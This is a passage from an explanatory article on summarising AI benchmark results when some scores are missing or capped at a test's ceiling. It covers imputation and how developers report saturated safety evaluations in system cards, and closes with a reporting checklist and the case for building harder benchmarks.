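| Anything from 0 to 100 | 80.1 to 90.1 | 89.5 to 92 | 95.3 to 99 | 100 | 50% to 60% |
| Model left out | 89.0 | 91 | 96 | 100 | 56% |
| Normal draws, on average | 89.0 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 100.1 | 55% |

The median stops falling once the missing score is below 88, while the mean keeps going down. In the worst case the median is 2.5 points too high and the mean almost ten. (With half of a column missing, as in the ARC-AGI-3 column, the median would lose this advantage.)

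It also helps to look for the weakest assumption that supports a figure. The median is 92 as long as the missing score is at least 93. A reader who finds "96 to 100" too optimistic may still accept this weaker assumption and get the same median.

The 90th percentile of the test scores is 100, whatever the tenth model scored. But the two models with 100% could have abilities anywhere above the test's ceiling, so the 90th percentile of ability is undetermined and the analyst should report it as "at least 100".

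These figures describe only the ten models. If the ten are a random sample from a wider group, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest has about a 98% chance of containing the group's median. That range is 78 to 100, so the missing score is a minor problem for claims about the wider group.

### Which summaries survive

The next table gives the general pattern. The middle column assumes that scores are missing at random and that the analyst fills them in by normal imputation. The last column assumes that the analyst wants to describe ability and leaves capped scores at the ceiling. If the analyst wants to describe only the test scores, capped scores are exact and every summary in the last column remains valid.

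| Summary | Missing at random | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mostly, if the relationship between benchmarks is nearly straight | No, too low by an unknown amount |
| Median | Often not, because the bell curve has the wrong shape | Yes, if fewer than half the scores are capped |
| Percentile below the ceiling | Often not, though a few come out right | Yes, exactly |
| Percentile above the ceiling | No, such a score is impossible | No, only "at least the ceiling" |
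| Standard deviation | Roughly, but it depends on which models are missing | No, too small |
| Skewness | No, too close to zero | No, depends on unseen ability |
| Ranking | Not from random draws, fairly well from best predictions | Yes, except among models tied at the ceiling |
| Share of models above a threshold | Often not, for the same reason as percentiles | Yes, if the threshold is below the ceiling |
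| Trend over time | Mostly, if the trend is straight and the imputation uses release dates | No, too flat |

The entries that begin with "mostly" or "roughly" hold only under some conditions. In von Hippel's simulation, for example, the standard deviation could be too high or too low, depending on which values were missing. Neither column covers scores that a developer saw and withheld. For those, an analyst can give bounds or scenarios, as in the ten-model example.

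Rankings and percentiles need different kinds of imputation. In the example, 58% of the normal draws fall below 91, and each of these puts a strong model in the bottom half of the table. Imputing best predictions instead orders the models better but makes the spread of scores too narrow.

Capping can make progress appear to slow when it has not. If the best model's ability goes from 80 to 90, 100 and 110 in successive years and the ceiling is 100, the recorded scores are 80, 90, 100 and 100. A straight line fitted to them rises by 7 points a year instead of 10. The yearly median across all new models would show the correct trend for longer, until half of a year's models were at the ceiling.

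### How developers report saturated evaluations

AI developers get capped scores when a safety test becomes too easy. They use these tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

The developer usually wants to know whether a capability has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is below the ceiling, a capped score shows that it has. If the threshold is higher, a capped score leaves the question open, because it shows only that the model's ability is at least at the ceiling, and ruling out a crossing requires an upper bound below the threshold.

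Anthropic was in this position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests and risks, reports results on a set of automated research tasks. Earlier models' failures on these tasks had served as evidence that they lacked skills needed to speed up AI research dramatically. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the thresholds. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provide evidence that the model lacks those skills, and did not try to extrapolate beyond the ceiling.

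Anthropic stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1, because recent models all did about equally well on them, and kept those it calls unbounded. One of these measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and Claude Opus 4.6 a 190-fold one. The score still depends on the setup, since Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental harness. Another of the remaining tasks is actually bounded, because its score is a pass rate. Mythos Preview passed 77.2% of its tests, below the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work, so this task was not saturated.

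Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on its staff's experience with Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could not replace its researchers, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. One of 18 survey participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Relying on staff judgment is reasonable when a test is capped, though outsiders cannot check that judgment as they can check a score.

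The same card contains two criteria that a ceiling cannot distort. More than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a sign of one level of capability, and 4s from a third of the experts as a sign of a higher level. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. If a model were far more helpful than the top grade describes, the average grade would be too low, but the median and the share of 4s would still be correct.

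Anthropic also measured whether its models were improving faster than before, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Anthropic fitted the trend with three different breakpoints and found that recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress. Anthropic was right to report the whole range, because its threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI itself, and a single breakpoint could have put the estimate on either side of 2. Anthropic used other evidence, including interviews with the researchers involved, to argue that AI had not caused the acceleration.

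Omitted tests leave gaps in later score tables. Anthropic left out biological and chemical evaluations that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It left out another because expert testing had superseded it, and one more because of doubts about its tasks and scoring. An analyst can use these reasons to classify the gaps, but would have to guess if the table showed only a dash.

By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, classifies one test result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. The test measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation.

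The simulated targets are a good reason for doubt, since real people may be harder to manipulate. Saturation is a good reason only if it means that plainly harmless models also reach this range, because the threshold is then too low to be useful and the result is less worrying. If it means instead that the score is capped, the model may be more capable than the score suggests, which makes the result more worrying. Anyone who reports that a test is saturated should say which meaning they intend.

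Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as more capable than Opus 5 on the same test and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. If the test was saturated for Mythos 5.1, the small gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 is weak evidence of how their capabilities compare. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 may still be informative if Opus 5 was clearly below the ceiling.

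### A reporting checklist

Guidance for people who publish evaluations has a broad aim. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international network for AI measurement, asks for enough information that others can understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For a summary of incomplete or capped scores, that means at least the following:

- the number of models, of missing scores and of capped scores
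- the assumed reason for each gap and the evidence for it
- the ceiling, and how the analyst determined it
- the version of the benchmark, the harness and who ran the test
- "at least" in front of any value that depends on capped scores, if the summary is about ability
- the imputation method, including the predictors and any rounding of impossible values
- the result under a second distribution or a second assumption
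- the result from the unfilled column

The ceiling belongs on the list because developers may consider a test saturated at scores well below 100%. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated at a score of 94%. Whether that score is capped depends on the test's real ceiling.

Versions and setups matter for a similar reason. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often report different benchmarks, and that even on the same one they may use different versions, tools or settings. Near a ceiling, where a point or two separates the leading models, the effect of such a difference on scores can easily exceed the gap between them. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that leaderboards also publish confidence intervals and the spread among the top scores, so that readers don't mistake noise for progress.

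None of this has to take up much space. For the ten models, the following would be enough:

> The median score of the ten models is 92%, with two at the 100% ceiling. One of the ten scores is unpublished, and we assume it is at least 93% based on the model's other results. Without that model, the median is 91%.

No second distribution is necessary here because there is no imputation. A claim about the 75th percentile would need its range, 96% to 99%.

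### When someone needs one number

An analyst can often report a single number by choosing a summary that does not depend on the unknown values, such as the median of 92. This is useful to a regulator, a buyer or a release committee, who may object that a range does not help them make a yes-or-no decision. Their objection is fair when the range is much wider than necessary.

A decision that depends on a threshold is clear if the whole range falls on one side of it. Suppose a policy applies once the median reaches 90. In the ten-model example, that happens if the missing score is 89 or more, so even a cautious guess about the tenth model is enough to decide. If the policy instead applies once the mean exceeds 90, the missing score has to be above 99. A single imputed mean of 89.9 would look like a clear answer even though the decision depends on one unpublished result, so the committee would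 do better to ask the developer for the score.

When nobody can obtain the score, the choice of which end of the range to use should depend on whether overestimating or underestimating capability would do more harm. A safety committee may use the highest plausible capability, and a buyer the lowest. Each then has one number and knows in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

A score is also not much help without a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Mythos 5.2's scores went up in exercises on biological threats, but it was unclear what higher score would have triggered the next level of safeguards. No submitted plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so saturation was not the problem. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold, but thinks that such assessments ultimately rest on impressions. Setting the threshold and a rule for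 capped and missing results in advance would make it harder to adjust the interpretation after seeing the scores.

### Spending on harder tasks instead

Better imputation cannot recover differences that a test did not measure, so the money may be better spent on new tasks. A rough calculation shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose two models get 97% and 98% of independent questions right. For the one-point gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the number of questions has to be

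$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(0.97 \times 0.03 + 0.98 \times 0.02)}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}870.$$

In the simplest item response model, the same two models would get about 50% and 60% on questions hard enough to bring the weaker one down to 50%. The gap is then ten times as large, and about 180 questions are enough. (Comparing the models question by question would reduce both numbers.)

Akhtar and colleagues likewise recommend larger test sets or harder examples, regular updates, and a rule, written when the benchmark is designed, for when to revise or retire it. In their data, benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. They found no such pattern for benchmarks with private questions, but they had only four of these, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help. They add that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and the models have mastered the task, there is no need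 for a harder version just to restore a ranking.

Hard tasks are expensive when people also have to complete them. Timing two experts on each of 40 tasks that take a working week requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, not counting task design or failed attempts. If models are improving quickly, the new test may not stay useful for long.

A harder benchmark also replaces capped scores with missing ones at first, because nobody has run it on the older models. Half of the ARC-AGI-3 column was still empty eight months after the benchmark's release. Testers can limit this problem by running a new benchmark on a few older models of different strengths as well as on the latest ones. Those models then have scores on both tests, which can be used to impute missing scores across the range of ability.
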